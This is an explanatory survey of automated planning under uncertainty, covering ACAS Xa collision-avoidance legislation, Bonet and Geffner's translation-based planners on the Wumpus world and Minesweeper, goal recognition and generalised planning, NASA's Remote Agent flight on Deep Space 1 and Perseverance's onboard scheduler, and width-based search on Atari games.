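The FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) lists ACAS Xa as one of four systems that aircraft may use in US airspace to meet the requirement for resolution advisories. The others are three versions of TCAS II, including version 7.1. For the crew, ACAS Xa works much like TCAS, with fewer unwanted advisories. The FAA advises operators to consider upgrading to the latest version during maintenance, but does not require them to replace TCAS.

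Congress began to consider such a requirement after an American Airlines jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington on 29 January 2025, killing all 67 people aboard. A House bill, the ALERT Act (H.R. 7613), would make the FAA require ACAS Xa on aircraft that must now carry TCAS. According to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *ANS to H.R. 7613, the Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency Act* (2026), the deadline would be the end of 2031, or the end of 2033 if new standards made further upgrades necessary. The FAA could extend either deadline by up to two years. The system would have to use both transponder interrogation and ADS-B In, which receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. Civil helicopters in the busiest airspace would need a related system, ACAS Xr, whose standards were not yet finished.

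The bill would also require the FAA to study whether the system could safely give advisories closer to the ground. The two aircraft collided a few hundred feet above the Potomac River, below the altitude at which these systems stop issuing resolution advisories. A better table would therefore not have produced an advisory unless the cutoff had also been changed.

The House passed the bill 396 to 10 in April 2026 (CBS News, *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*). The Senate had already passed a competing bill, the ROTOR Act, which failed in the House by one vote in February. Victims' families objected that the technologies in the House bill were not ready for the market and that airlines would ask for exemptions.

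On 17 November 2026, Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell announced an agreement to require ADS-B In on airliners and other civilian aircraft. *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (Funk, 2026) reports that Cruz expected Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year, but that lawmakers still had to settle the provisions for military aircraft. ADS-B In shows pilots where nearby aircraft are, and requiring it would not by itself replace the TCAS rules. The announcement left open whether the final bill would keep the House's requirement for ACAS Xa.

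## Acting with hidden information: the Wumpus world and translation into classical planning

The solver behind ACAS X computed its table for a single decision problem, which engineers had spent years modelling. A general planner should also be able to act on incomplete information, but in any domain. According to Geffner, researchers can build such a planner either by writing a dedicated solver for a richer model, such as the POMDP, or by translating the problem into classical planning and giving it to an existing classical planner. Translation uses the speed of classical planners, but it has to turn a problem with hidden facts into one without any.

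### What two observations reveal

The usual example is the Wumpus world, a game from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. An agent starts in the lower left corner of a 4 × 4 grid and must find a piece of gold. Some cells contain deadly pits, and one contains a monster called the wumpus. The agent smells a stench if its cell shares a side with the wumpus's cell, feels a breeze if its cell shares a side with a pit cell, and sees a glitter if the gold is in its own cell. With three pits, Geffner and Bonet count slightly more than 35 million states.

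Let (x, y) be the cell in column x and row y. In Geffner and Bonet's example, the agent starts in (1, 1) and senses nothing, so both neighbouring cells are safe and the wumpus is in one of the other 13 cells. The agent moves to (1, 2), where it smells a stench but feels no breeze. It then goes back and tries (2, 1), where it feels a breeze but smells no stench.

| Cell | What (1, 2) reveals | What (2, 1) reveals | Conclusion |
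|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | No pit, perhaps the wumpus | Nothing | The wumpus is here |
| (2, 2) | No pit, perhaps the wumpus | No wumpus, perhaps a pit | Safe |
| (3, 1) | Nothing | No wumpus, perhaps a pit | A pit is here |

To conclude that (2, 2) is safe, the agent has to remember what it sensed in one cell and combine it with what it senses in the other, because neither observation is enough on its own.

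A programmer could write these inferences into a Wumpus program. In 2010 Geffner set a harder challenge, building a domain-independent solver that could play the game on large grids. The only general solver he knew that could play it at all was a POMDP solver called GPT, which could not handle large grids. Part of the difficulty is that a complete solution has to cover every series of observations the agent might receive and can be exponentially large. Planners can avoid this by working online, which means planning for the current situation, acting, and planning again after learning something new.

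### Turning facts into knowledge

Bonet and Geffner (2011), in *Planning under Partial Observability by Classical Replanning*, built an online planner on a translation that describes what the agent knows instead of what is true. It replaces each fact L with two new facts:

- KL, the agent knows that L is true;
- K¬L, the agent knows that L is false.

The translation replaces each fact with two facts about what the agent knows. "Pit in (2, 2)", for example, becomes "the agent knows that (2, 2) has a pit" and "the agent knows that (2, 2) has no pit". If neither holds, the agent doesn't know whether (2, 2) has a pit. An action that required a fact L now requires KL, which means that the agent knows L. The agent may not know where the pits are, but it always knows which facts it knows, so the translated problem has a fully known initial state.

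Sensing is harder to translate, because no one can know a sensor's reading in advance. The translation adds two actions for each sensor, one that makes KL true and one that makes K¬L true. The planner can use either if the agent is in a position to sense L and doesn't yet know whether L is true. The world determines the reading in the real problem, but the translation lets the planner pick whichever reading helps it reach the goal. Bonet and Geffner call this planning under optimism.

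Other actions represent deductions. Suppose an agent has to pick up an object that is in one of three places, and the agent is in the first. The shortest plan for the translated problem is to assume that the object is in the first place and pick it up. If it isn't there, the next plan is to go to the second place, assume that the object is there and pick it up. If that fails too, the last plan needs no assumption, because a deduction action can establish that the object is in the third place once the other two are ruled out.

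This translation can miss things an agent ought to know. For example, a robot without sensors is in a corridor of three cells but doesn't know which cell it is in. Each move takes it one cell to the right unless it is already at the right-hand end, so after two moves it must be in cell 3. But the basic translation only has rules such as "if the robot knows it is in cell 1, then after moving it knows it is in cell 2", which never apply here.

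Héctor Palacios and Geffner had solved this problem in 2009 by using facts that depend on a starting assumption, such as "in cell 3 if it started in cell 1". Once "in cell 3" holds for every possible start, the robot knows it is there. This can require many more facts. Bonet and Geffner (2014) calculate in *Flexible and Scalable Partially Observable Planning with Linear Translations* that 500 yes-or-no facts can become a million in a translation that tracks sensing this way, compared with 1,000 in the basic one.

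Their 2014 planner, LW1, keeps the small translation and adds rules about what the agent can exclude. No move to the right ends in cell 1, so after any such move the robot knows it isn't there. If it already knew it wasn't in cell 1, it now also knows it isn't in cell 2. After two moves to the right, cell 3 is the only possibility left.

### Four plans to reach the gold

LW1 translates the problem, calls the classical planner FF, and executes the plan up to the first assumption, where it reads the real sensor. If the reading matches the assumption, LW1 continues the plan. Otherwise it adds what it has learned and calls FF again.

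In the Wumpus world, suppose that the gold is in (2, 3) and that the model allows the agent to enter a cell only if the cell is safe. In the translated problem, the agent must then know that it is safe. The loop might go as follows:

1. The agent starts in (1, 1). The first plan is to move up to (1, 2), assume a glitter and pick up the gold. The agent moves, but finds a stench and no gold.
2. The agent can't enter (1, 3) or (2, 2), because either might contain the wumpus. The new plan is to go back, move right to (2, 1) and assume a glitter there. The agent finds a breeze and no gold.
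3. The agent now knows that (2, 2) is safe, so the next plan is to move up and find the gold there. The agent senses nothing in (2, 2), which means that (2, 3) and (3, 2) are safe as well.
4. The planner assumes that the gold is in (2, 3). The agent moves up, sees the glitter and picks up the gold.

The optimism affects where the agent looks, but it doesn't make the agent enter a cell based on a guess. The planner can only assume a reading that the agent is about to take, and LW1 checks that reading before executing any action that depends on it. A wrong assumption therefore leads to a detour and another call to the planner. Brafman and Shani's *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* describes a related planner, SDR, which follows a classical plan for as long as this is safe and then replans.

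### When the agent must reach the goal

Bonet and Geffner prove that LW1 reaches the goal if the problem has no dead ends and a width of 1. The width is the largest number of uncertain variables that interact through observations or the effects of actions. A planner has to track interacting variables together, and the number of combinations of their values grows exponentially with the width.

A problem with width 1 can still have a huge number of possible states. In one of the 2011 test problems, the agent has to collect 18 balls on a 9 × 9 grid and deliver each to a place that depends on its colour. The balls' positions are unknown, as is which of four colours each one has, so there are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁵ possible initial states. But because finding one ball gives no information about the others, the planner can keep separate lists of 81 possible positions and four possible colours for each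 ball, or 1,530 entries for all 18 balls.

The proof depends on these lists, which never get longer in a width-1 problem because every action has a predictable effect. LW1 replans only when an observation contradicts an assumption, and each contradiction shortens a list. It therefore can't replan more times than the total length of the lists at the start.

The no-dead-ends condition matters because an optimistic planner can make a wrong choice that the agent can't undo. Suppose the gold is in one of two rooms, each behind a door that locks once the agent has gone through, and the correct room is written on a note in the next corridor. The planner skips the note, assumes that the gold is in the nearer room, and may lock the agent in the wrong one. Bonet and Geffner acknowledged this limitation in 2011.

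### Results on Wumpus and Minesweeper

LW1 solved every Wumpus problem in the 2014 experiments. Bonet and Geffner also tested it on Minesweeper, where a player opens cells on a grid and each opened cell shows how many of its neighbours contain mines. They ran 100 random instances at each grid size.

| Problem | Hidden dangers | Solved, out of 100 | Average number of actions | Average total time (s) | Time without loading files (s) |
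|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wumpus 5 × 5 | 1 monster, 1 pit | 100 | 15 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Wumpus 10 × 10 | 2 monsters, 2 pits | 100 | 61 | 183 | 9 |
| Wumpus 15 × 15 | 4 monsters, 4 pits | 100 | 121 | 3,210 | 70 |
| Minesweeper 4 × 4 | 3 mines | 35 | 18 | 11 | 0.6 |
| Minesweeper 8 × 8 | 10 mines | 43 | 66 | 3,488 | 123 |

The width of a Wumpus problem is the number of monsters or the number of pits, whichever is greater. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the two larger grids, and LW1's perfect score there is an experimental result.

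In 2014, 15 × 15 Wumpus problems took over 53 minutes on average to solve. Most of that time went on FF reading and preparing its input files again on each of about 110 calls, which a better implementation could largely avoid. The remaining 70 seconds, for 121 actions, are a fairer measure of the method. In 2018 Geffner described these problems as solved "consistently very fast", but not all users would call 70 seconds very fast.

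LW1 did much worse on Minesweeper, even though Bonet and Geffner had kept only boards that another of their programs could solve with a hand-written strategy. All the cells can interact, so the width is the number of cells. LW1 also draws conclusions only by unit propagation, which isn't always enough. If one number means that exactly one of cells A and B has a mine, and another means that exactly one of A, B and C does, then C is safe. Unit propagation can't find this because neither number alone determines whether any particular cell has a mine. Bonet and Geffner point out that the other program uses a more powerful inference method that still runs in polynomial time, and that LW1 could use it too.

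On the standard benchmarks, LW1 mostly needed fewer actions than HCP, a planner that aims for a nearby useful observation before the final goal. In one problem with coloured balls, LW1 averaged 127 actions against HCP's 320. HCP was clearly better in Rocksample. On one problem there, it needed 115 actions and half a second, while LW1 needed 192 actions and 123 seconds.

### Ignoring the unlucky outcomes

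Translation into classical planning can also handle uncertainty about what an action will do. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) removes the probabilities from an MDP, calls FF, and follows the plan until something unexpected happens. Then it calls FF again from the new state.

FF-Replan has two versions. One keeps only the most likely outcome of each action. The other turns every outcome into a separate action, so if a robot's gripper sometimes slips, FF can choose between "pick up and succeed" and "pick up and slip". FF chooses the first. If the gripper slips, the robot tries again, which is a sensible policy for that problem.

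The most-likely-outcome version of FF-Replan won the first international probabilistic planning competition in 2004, although most of the other entries used MDP methods. Yoon and colleagues later ran the all-outcomes version on the 135 problems of the 2006 competition, and it did better than the official winner. They regarded FF-Replan as a baseline and hoped someone would soon beat it.

Keeping only the most likely outcome can make a solvable problem look impossible. If a door opens on 40% of attempts, the most likely outcome is that it stays shut, so FF finds no plan that goes through it. In a 2004 travel problem, the most-likely-outcome version failed every trial and the all-outcomes version succeeded in all of them.

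Both versions can fail when an unlucky outcome cannot be undone. Suppose a short road leads to the goal in one drive, with a 40% chance of a flat tyre and no spare, while a longer road takes three drives but always reaches the goal. One version leaves the flat tyre out of its model, and the other treats avoiding it as a choice open to the planner. Both take the short road because it needs fewer drives, so they reach the goal only 60% of the time. In 2004 both versions failed most trials of problems like this, including one with blocks that may explode. Results in 2006 were better, but Yoon and colleagues found that many of those problems required little care and that FF-Replan had been lucky in some of the others.

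One remedy is to sample possible futures. For each sample, the planner fixes the outcome of every uncertain action, then calculates how well each first move would do. In the two-road example, the short road fails in about 40% of the samples, so the planner takes the long one. Yoon, Fern and colleagues (2008) report in *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight* that a planner of this kind outperformed FF-Replan on many problems. It can still choose badly, because the plan for each sample can rely on future outcomes that the agent won't know when it acts.

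All of these methods need the agent to see the state that results from each action. Geffner noted in 2010 that in a POMDP, the agent can't tell when its plan has gone wrong or which state to replan from.

### A controller with two states

The plans so far are lists of actions. Bonet, Palacios and Geffner showed in 2009 that a classical planner can also compute a finite-state controller, a small set of rules with a limited memory. A rule (q, o, a, q′) means that in memory state q, after observation o, the controller does action a and switches to memory state q′. A controller has at most one rule for each combination of q and o.

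Geffner's example is a marker that has to end up on a green block somewhere among towers of blocks. It starts on the table at the left and moves one cell at a time. It can tell whether its cell is empty, contains a green block or contains a block of another colour, and whether it is at table level. It stops at a green block. The solution moves right along the table, and climbs up and down each tower it meets. Six rules are enough for this:

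| Memory state | Observation | Move | Next memory state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | Table level, empty | Right | Searching |
| Searching | Table level, other colour | Up | Searching |
| Searching | Above the table, other colour | Up | Searching |
| Searching | Above the table, empty | Down | Returning |
| Returning | Above the table, other colour | Down | Returning |
| Returning | Table level, other colour | Right | Searching |

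The marker needs the memory because the bottom of a tower looks the same before and after the climb. Without the memory, the marker would go up and down the first tower forever.

To find such a controller, the translation turns every possible rule into an action for the classical planner. With two memory states, six observations and four directions, there are 2 × 6 × 4 × 2 = 96 rules. A rule's action has the same effect as its move, but only when the memory state and the observation, which extra facts keep track of, match the rule. The planner searches for a sequence of rules that reaches the goal without using two different rules for the same situation, and the rules in that sequence form the controller.

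Bonet, Palacios and Geffner gave the planner one arrangement of blocks, but the controller works for any number of blocks in any arrangement. It contains no reference to a particular tower or position, and its two memory states leave little room to encode one. Solving a single instance doesn't prove that a controller generalises, though. For another problem, a controller might work on the given example by coincidence, so someone would have to test it on others or prove that it works for all of them.

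### Working out someone else's goal

A planner can also run the reasoning in reverse and infer an agent's goal from its actions. Miquel Ramírez and Geffner proposed a method for this in 2010, based on the assumption that people and machines tend to choose low-cost plans. Given a list of possible goals and a sequence of observed actions O, it computes two costs for each goal G:

- c⁺(G), the cost of the cheapest plan for G that includes the observed actions;
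- c⁻(G), the cost of the cheapest plan for G that doesn't.

The difference Δ(G) = c⁻(G) − c⁺(G) is high if the observed actions help to reach G and low if they are a detour. The method converts Δ(G) into the likelihood P(O | G) with an increasing function, then uses Bayes's rule to get the probability of each goal. The method takes two planner calls per goal.

Suppose an agent in the middle of a large open grid moves up twice. It could be heading for any of three targets, which are equally likely at first. Using 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)) as the function gives:

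| Target, from the starting cell | c⁺ | c⁻ | Δ | Probability of this goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 up | 3 | 5 | 2 | 63% |
| 3 up and 2 right | 5 | 5 | 0 | 36% |
| 3 right | 7 | 3 | −4 | 1% |

The target on the right is unlikely because an agent heading there would have wasted four moves. The target straight ahead is more likely than the diagonal one because an agent heading for the diagonal target could equally have started by going right.

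Geffner contrasts this with a learned classifier, which would need examples from each new domain. The planner needs only a model, but the model has to describe the problem as the observed agent understands it. If the agent doesn't know about a shortcut, its sensible route will look like a detour. An agent that wants to hide its goal could also take detours on purpose. The method also can't identify a goal missing from the list, and will spread the probability over the wrong ones.

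### One solution for a family of problems

The controller for the green block solves a family of problems, and computing such solutions is called generalised planning. Another such family is putting block A on block B, with any number of blocks in any initial arrangement. A classical planner would produce a new action sequence for each arrangement, whereas a generalised planner searches for one policy that covers them all.

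To do this, it can work with a few features that every problem in the family shares. For A and B, Geffner says that the numbers of blocks above A and above B are enough, together with a few yes-or-no features. Moving the top block above A to the table reduces the number above A by one. The planner doesn't need the exact numbers, only whether each is zero. A solution has three rules:

1. If there are blocks above A, move the top one to the table.
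2. If there are none above A but some above B, move the top block above B to the table.
3. If there are none above either, put A on B.

Each use of either of the first two rules removes a block from above A or B, and neither rule puts one back. The process therefore ends, however many blocks there are.

These rules look much like a program, and the hand-written Gripper routine, which works for any number of balls, is also a generalised plan. But a solver computes the rules from a description of the family of problems. Geffner sees generalised planning as common ground between planning and learning. A classical planner computes the answer to one problem, whereas a generalised planner and a reinforcement learner both produce a function that gives answers for many.

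Somebody still has to choose the features, and in 2018 Geffner listed learning them automatically as an open challenge. The policy also depends on what the problems in the family have in common. For example, the three rules assume that the table always has room for another block. They would fail on a crowded table, where the planner would need a feature for free space to compute a working policy.

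## Remote Agent: a spacecraft run from models in 1999

The Wumpus planners acted only in simulated worlds. NASA had already used goals and models to control real hardware in May 1999, when a program called Remote Agent ran parts of the Deep Space 1 spacecraft. NASA had launched Deep Space 1 the previous October to test new technology, including an ion engine. NASA's Ames Research Center and Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) jointly developed Remote Agent over four years for about $8 million.

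### Goals instead of timed commands

Operators normally control a spacecraft by sending it a long sequence of commands, each set to run at a fixed time. With Remote Agent, they could instead send goals, such as photographing certain asteroids during the next week and running the engine 90% of the time. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), NASA's report on the flight, explains what the developers hoped to gain.

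When equipment fails during a fixed sequence, a spacecraft usually has to wait while people on Earth diagnose the problem, write new commands and check them. Engineers can prepare a sequence that survives many faults, but the analysis is expensive, so they traditionally did this only for critical manoeuvres such as the Cassini probe's entry into orbit around Saturn. A spacecraft that plans for itself can look for another way to reach its goals, and it needs less time on NASA's overbooked ground antennas.

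Engineers also write "flight rules" for every mission, such as a rule that the camera must not take pictures while the engine is thrusting. They traditionally use these rules to check command sequences people write, but a planner can use the same rules to generate the sequences.

### Three programs and their models

Remote Agent's planner and scheduler took the goals and the spacecraft's current state and produced a plan. The plan's actions took time and could overlap, unlike those of a classical planner, so the planner placed them on parallel timelines for the engine, the camera, the spacecraft's pointing direction and so on. Under one rule in its model, thrusting required 2,416 watts, the spacecraft had to point in a constant direction throughout, and the engine had to be on standby immediately before and after. To satisfy a goal that required thrust, the planner therefore had to add the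 standby periods, find enough power and, if necessary, schedule a turn. A plan had 15 to 25 executable activities and took 50 to 90 minutes to compute on the spacecraft's processor.

The executive carried out the plan. It broke each activity into commands, ran several activities at once and checked that the states they depended on still held. If a device that should have been on shut off, the executive tried to turn it back on.

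Livingstone, the diagnosis engine, identified which components had failed and found a way around the failure. *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems* (Williams, 1996) had described it three years before the flight.

| Part | Declared in a model | Written by hand for the spacecraft |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and scheduler | Activities, states, resources and the constraints between them | Advice on which choices to try first; outside navigation and pointing software that supplied asteroid targets and turn times |
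| Executive | The plan it received, with its time limits and constraints | Procedures for breaking activities into commands |
| Livingstone | The modes of each component and the connections between components | Monitors that turned sensor readings into categories such as "high" or "low" |

The executive is the least model-based of the three parts, although Bernard and colleagues use the term for all of them. Its procedure for thrusting, for example, had one method for an engine on standby (turn on the power, set the thrust level, then change the steering mode) and another for an engine already running (change the thrust level). A programmer had worked out both methods in advance, and the executive could choose between them but not derive a new one from a description of the engine.

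### Diagnosing a stuck valve

Livingstone's model of a valve is a diagram with four modes: open, closed, stuck open and stuck closed. Commands move a working valve between open and closed but have no effect on a stuck one. Each mode also has a rule about flow. For example, a closed valve, stuck or not, lets nothing through. The model leaves out the exact flow rate, which makes it easier to write and check but means it can't predict precisely how a damaged spacecraft will perform.

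Suppose the executive commands a fuel valve to open. From the previous state and the command, Livingstone predicts that the valve is now open, that the flow sensor will detect fuel and that the engine will produce thrust. Instead, the sensor reports no flow and the spacecraft isn't accelerating. Each observation contradicts a set of assumptions:

- the missing flow means that the tank has fuel, the valve is open and the flow sensor works cannot all be true;
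- the missing thrust means that the tank has fuel, the valve is open and the engine works cannot all be true.

Researchers call such a set of assumptions a conflict. Every acceptable diagnosis must give up at least one assumption from each conflict. With some illustrative probabilities for the faults, assumed to be independent, the candidates are:

| Candidate diagnosis | Explains the missing flow | Explains the missing thrust | Approximate prior probability |
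|---|---|---|---|
| Flow sensor failed | Yes | No | 0.02 |
| Valve stuck closed | Yes | Yes | 0.01 |
| Tank empty | Yes | Yes | 0.001 |
| Flow sensor and engine both failed | Yes | Yes | 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.0001 |

Livingstone tries candidates in order of probability and uses the conflicts to skip combinations that can't work. It rejects the sensor failure because a broken flow sensor doesn't stop the engine, and it chooses the stuck valve. It finds only the most likely combination that is consistent with the observations, whereas a Bayesian network solver would compute the probability of each fault.

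Livingstone then uses the same model to find a repair. The executive's goal is still thrust, so Livingstone searches for the lowest-cost set of commands that leads to a state with thrust. In the model, the stuck valve cannot be opened, but a spacecraft with a second engine can use that one instead. In a similar example from Williams (2011), the program deduces that a valve has stuck closed and that the valves of engine B will achieve the goal, so nobody has to write a rule linking that valve to that engine.

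Every component also has an "unknown" mode that is consistent with any behaviour, so Livingstone can detect a failure that no engineer foresaw, but it can't predict what the component will do next. The most likely diagnosis can also be wrong. Bernard and colleagues report that a later version kept several likely states in memory and, when new observations ruled those out, went back to less likely ones.

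### The flight in May 1999

The developers had prepared a six-day scenario, but replaced it with a two-day one after the Deep Space 1 managers added new restrictions in March 1999. Remote Agent would control the ion engine, the camera and some power switches, and work with the spacecraft's navigation and steering software. Real faults were unlikely to occur at the planned times, so the team simulated them by feeding Remote Agent false readings.

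The experiment began at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May. In the first simulated fault, the camera's power switch stuck in the "on" position. Livingstone recommended further attempts to turn it off, and when they failed, it diagnosed the switch as permanently stuck. The executive then abandoned the plan, put the spacecraft in a standby state and requested a new plan. The planner produced one that left the camera on.

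At around 7 a.m. on Tuesday, about 20 hours after the start, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not turned off the ion engine as expected. The executive had stopped carrying out the plan. The spacecraft was healthy, and the team ended the run after collecting information about the problem. The team estimated that Remote Agent had already met 70% of the experiment's objectives.

A new six-hour scenario on Friday covered the rest, with three more simulated faults. In the last, a thruster was stuck off, and Remote Agent switched to a different set of thrusters, according to SpaceDaily (1999). The readings couldn't identify the faulty thruster, but Livingstone could use the model to infer from an error in the spacecraft's orientation that one of two valves was stuck closed. The same change of control mode would compensate for either.

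A real fault also occurred on Friday, when a reading about the ion engine was lost before it reached Remote Agent and Livingstone's estimate of the engine's state became wrong. The error was harmless. The developers had known that Remote Agent was vulnerable to lost messages, but had decided that repeating the readings was beyond the scope of the experiment.

By the end of the week, Remote Agent had met 100% of its objectives. *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* (Rayman, 1999) also gives this figure. The objectives were capabilities to demonstrate, such as replanning after a failure. Meeting all of them in about a day of operation is good evidence that the parts worked together in flight, but much weaker evidence about how reliable they would be over a whole mission.

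### A deadlock in the executive

Tuesday's failure was an ordinary programming error. The planner had produced a valid plan and the models of the spacecraft were not at fault. The error was in the executive's hand-written Lisp code, where two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) could each end up waiting for the other:

1. The first thread checks whether a new event has arrived, finds none and decides to wait.
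2. Before it starts waiting, the second thread signals an event.
3. The first thread starts waiting without having noticed the signal.
4. The second thread can't signal again until it receives an event from the first, so both wait forever.

The fix is to make the check and the start of the wait a single step that no other thread can interrupt. The deadlock required such precise timing that it had never occurred in thousands of runs on the ground.

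A NASA group had found an error with the same pattern in the executive two years earlier. In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe using SPIN, a model checker that examines every order in which the steps of concurrent tasks can occur. They first had to reduce about 3,000 lines of Lisp to a 500-line model with a manageable number of states, which took 12 person-weeks. The checking took about one week and revealed five errors, four of them caused by unexpected timing. The executive's developers acknowledged that testing would probably not have found them.

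The 1997 check covered only the code that tasks used to reserve the spacecraft states they depended on. The code that failed in flight was in a different part of the executive, and programmers wrote it after the check ended. The group was evaluating the method and did not have the resources to verify the whole program.

After the failure, the same group tried to find the error without help from the Remote Agent team. On Friday afternoon some members began reading the code, and they picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The others built a model of those lines, and by Sunday morning the checker had found the deadlock. It helped that the group knew the failure involved communication between two processes, and that members of both subgroups recognised the pattern from 1997. The exercise shows that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspicion about a small piece of code, but not that it could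 have searched the whole executive in a weekend.

Bernard and colleagues concluded that they had concentrated their tests on the spacecraft models and had tested the general programs only as a side effect. They recommended formal methods for the general programs, because many missions can reuse them and share the cost. The models change with each spacecraft, so they need checking every time. *Simulation-Based Verification of Livingstone Applications* (Lindsey and Pecheur, 2003) describes a tool for checking them that systematically explores the situations a Livingstone application might face.

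### Testing plans nobody had written

The planner could fail by producing an incorrect plan or by finding no plan in time. Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000), in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, explain that the planner had billions of possible inputs and outputs, so testers could not write down the right plan for each case and compare the planner's output with it.

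The testers wrote down the requirements that every correct plan had to meet. Spacecraft engineers reviewed these requirements in English, the testers translated them into logic, and a program checked each plan against them. The program also checked that each plan obeyed the rules in the planner's model. This second check could reveal errors in the planner but not in the rules themselves, so the testers needed separate requirements.

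Remote Agent's testers described the inputs with 20 parameters, such as the start time, the length of a turn and whether the camera worked, and chose a few values for each. One set of 126 tests covered every pair of values. Another 119 tests changed one value at a time from a case known to work, which made the cause of a failure easier to find. Even with automation, a round of testing took nearly six work-weeks, about half of it spent updating the tests after changes to the models and interfaces.

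These two sets found 88% of the known defects that led to a wrong plan or no plan, but only half of those in the planner's search program and interfaces. They missed a failure that depended on a particular combination of the engine's start-up time, the time until the next photographs and the length of a turn. The testers had also assumed that turns took at most 20 minutes, but some could take over an hour.

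The late switch to the two-day scenario removed the spare time between activities, so the planner had to search harder and sometimes ran out of time. The team adjusted the scenario to avoid the worst cases, then had to make sure that the planner could cope with a fault at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two days. The testers studied the model to find 25 moments at which the form of the plan would change, and ran 88 tests at, near and between them. They found two more bugs and estimated that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of possible start times, for which they prepared a backup procedure.

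The planner made no errors in flight, but Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they had no objective measure of its reliability. Nobody knew how to measure how much of a planner's possible behaviour a set of tests covers.

### Why the managers hesitated

The planner worried the Deep Space 1 team more than Remote Agent's other two parts did. Flight controllers were used to knowing every command and its exact time in advance, but the planner could produce a sequence nobody had seen. To reassure them, the developers ran an identical planner on Earth to predict what the one in space would do. The controllers or the spacecraft's ordinary fault protection could also shut Remote Agent down with a single command.

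On the first day, the planner on the spacecraft backtracked much more than its copy had on the ground. The developers were alarmed, and later admitted that their reaction mirrored their critics' objections. The two planners turned out to have different lists of asteroids, so they were solving slightly different problems. The onboard planner still found a correct plan.

The managers' decisions after the deadlock suggest that they had come to trust the planner with new goals. The developers wrote a fix for the executive and designed the six-hour scenario, then tested both overnight. The managers accepted the scenario but rejected the fix because it had not been tested enough, and they thought the deadlock was very unlikely to happen again in six hours. The fix would have changed the software, while the scenario only gave tested software different goals.

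### Onboard planning since 1999

NASA was slow to give planners this role in routine operations. For the Spirit and Opportunity rovers, which reached Mars in 2004, operators used a planner on Earth. In 2007 engineers proposed an onboard scheduler called CASPER together with AEGIS, a program that selects targets for observation. According to JPL, only AEGIS won approval.

The Perseverance rover has used an onboard planner in primary operations since 5 October 2023 (Parjan and Gaines, 2024, *In OBP We Trust*). The planner addresses a problem that every earlier Mars rover had. Operators can't accurately predict how much time and energy an activity will take, so they had to schedule cautiously, and much of what they set aside could go unused. Perseverance had to achieve more each day than its predecessor Curiosity, and JPL (2024) presents onboard scheduling as one way to meet that requirement.

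People still choose Perseverance's activities. JPL says the operations team sends a file that lists them, marks some as optional and specifies how they depend on one another. The onboard planner decides when each activity runs, when the rover sleeps and when to heat its equipment. It makes a new schedule when the rover wakes up, when an activity fails, or when one finishes much earlier or later than expected. According to JPL (2025), it doesn't go back and move activities it has already placed, which keeps the computation short. It can therefore leave out an activity that a different arrangement would have had room for. Remote Agent's planner had more freedom, since it could backtrack and choose many of the activities itself, but it ran for only about a day. Perseverance's planner is now part of normal operations, and mission engineers report that the energy it saves has allowed more driving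 and sampling.

The rover's driving software is separate. By December 2025 Perseverance had driven more than 42 kilometres, steering itself around hazards for over 90% of that distance. That month, JPL also tested using generative AI to choose the waypoints for a drive, which human planners usually do. *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the rover completed two such drives on 8 and 10 December. They covered 210 and 246 metres, according to Starlust's *NASA's Perseverance rover successfully completes first AI-directed drive on Mars*. The team sent the commands from Earth, so the AI did part of the operators' work on the ground and did not replan on board.

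## Atari games: planning with a simulator, and learning instead of planning

Remote Agent could plan because engineers had written down how each valve, switch and engine behaved. For some problems nobody has written such a model, but there is a simulator. This is a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. Games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the late 1970s, are the best-known example in AI. The Arcade Learning Environment, which a group at the University of Alberta released in 2013, runs the games on an emulator and reports the score. Both planning and machine-learning researchers have used it, which allows an unusually direct comparison between a solver and a learner.

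A planner such as FF cannot be used with the Atari emulator, which provides points but no goal, and no preconditions or delete lists from which to compute a heuristic. Lipovetzky, Ramirez and Geffner (2015), in *Classical Planning with Simulators*, used a planner that doesn't need a goal, preconditions or delete lists.

### A search that keeps only novel states

The console's memory has 128 bytes with 256 possible values each, giving about 10³⁰⁸ possible states. Breadth-first search tries each action, then every sequence of two actions, and so on. In the Atari tests, it looked only about four actions ahead, or a third of a second of play, and rarely found a way to score.

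IW(1), the simplest version of a method called Iterated Width, is a breadth-first search that discards a new state unless it makes some feature true for the first time in the search. In Atari, a feature is a statement such as "byte 17 has the value 203". There are 128 bytes with 256 possible values each, which gives 32,768 features. Each state that IW(1) keeps must be the first to have at least one of these features, so it keeps at most 32,768 states. With 18 joystick actions to try from each, it generates at most 589,824 states.

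IW(2) keeps a state if it makes a pair of features true for the first time, and IW(*k*) does the same with combinations of *k* features. With a larger *k*, the search misses less but takes much more computation. Applied to the Atari memory, IW(2) could generate over 19 billion states.

IW(1) can miss the solution to a delivery problem with one truck and one package. At the start, the truck and the package are at A. Loading the package makes "package in truck" true for the first time, and driving the empty truck does the same for "truck at B", so IW(1) keeps both resulting states. If the truck then drives to B with the package on board, both facts have already been true in earlier states, so IW(1) discards the state that leads to a delivery. IW(2) keeps it because the two facts have not been true together before, and the next action unloads the package at B.

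### Why a width of 2 is often enough

The width of a problem is the smallest number *i* for which there is a chain of fact sets t₀, t₁, …, tₙ, each with at most *i* facts, such that:

- t₀ is true at the start;
- adding one action to any shortest plan for tₖ can give a shortest plan for tₖ₊₁;
- any shortest plan for tₙ is also a shortest plan for the goal.

For "package at B", the chain is "truck at A", then "package in truck", then "package in truck and truck at B", then the goal. The largest set in this chain has two facts, and no chain of single facts works because no single fact takes exactly two actions to reach. The width is therefore 2.

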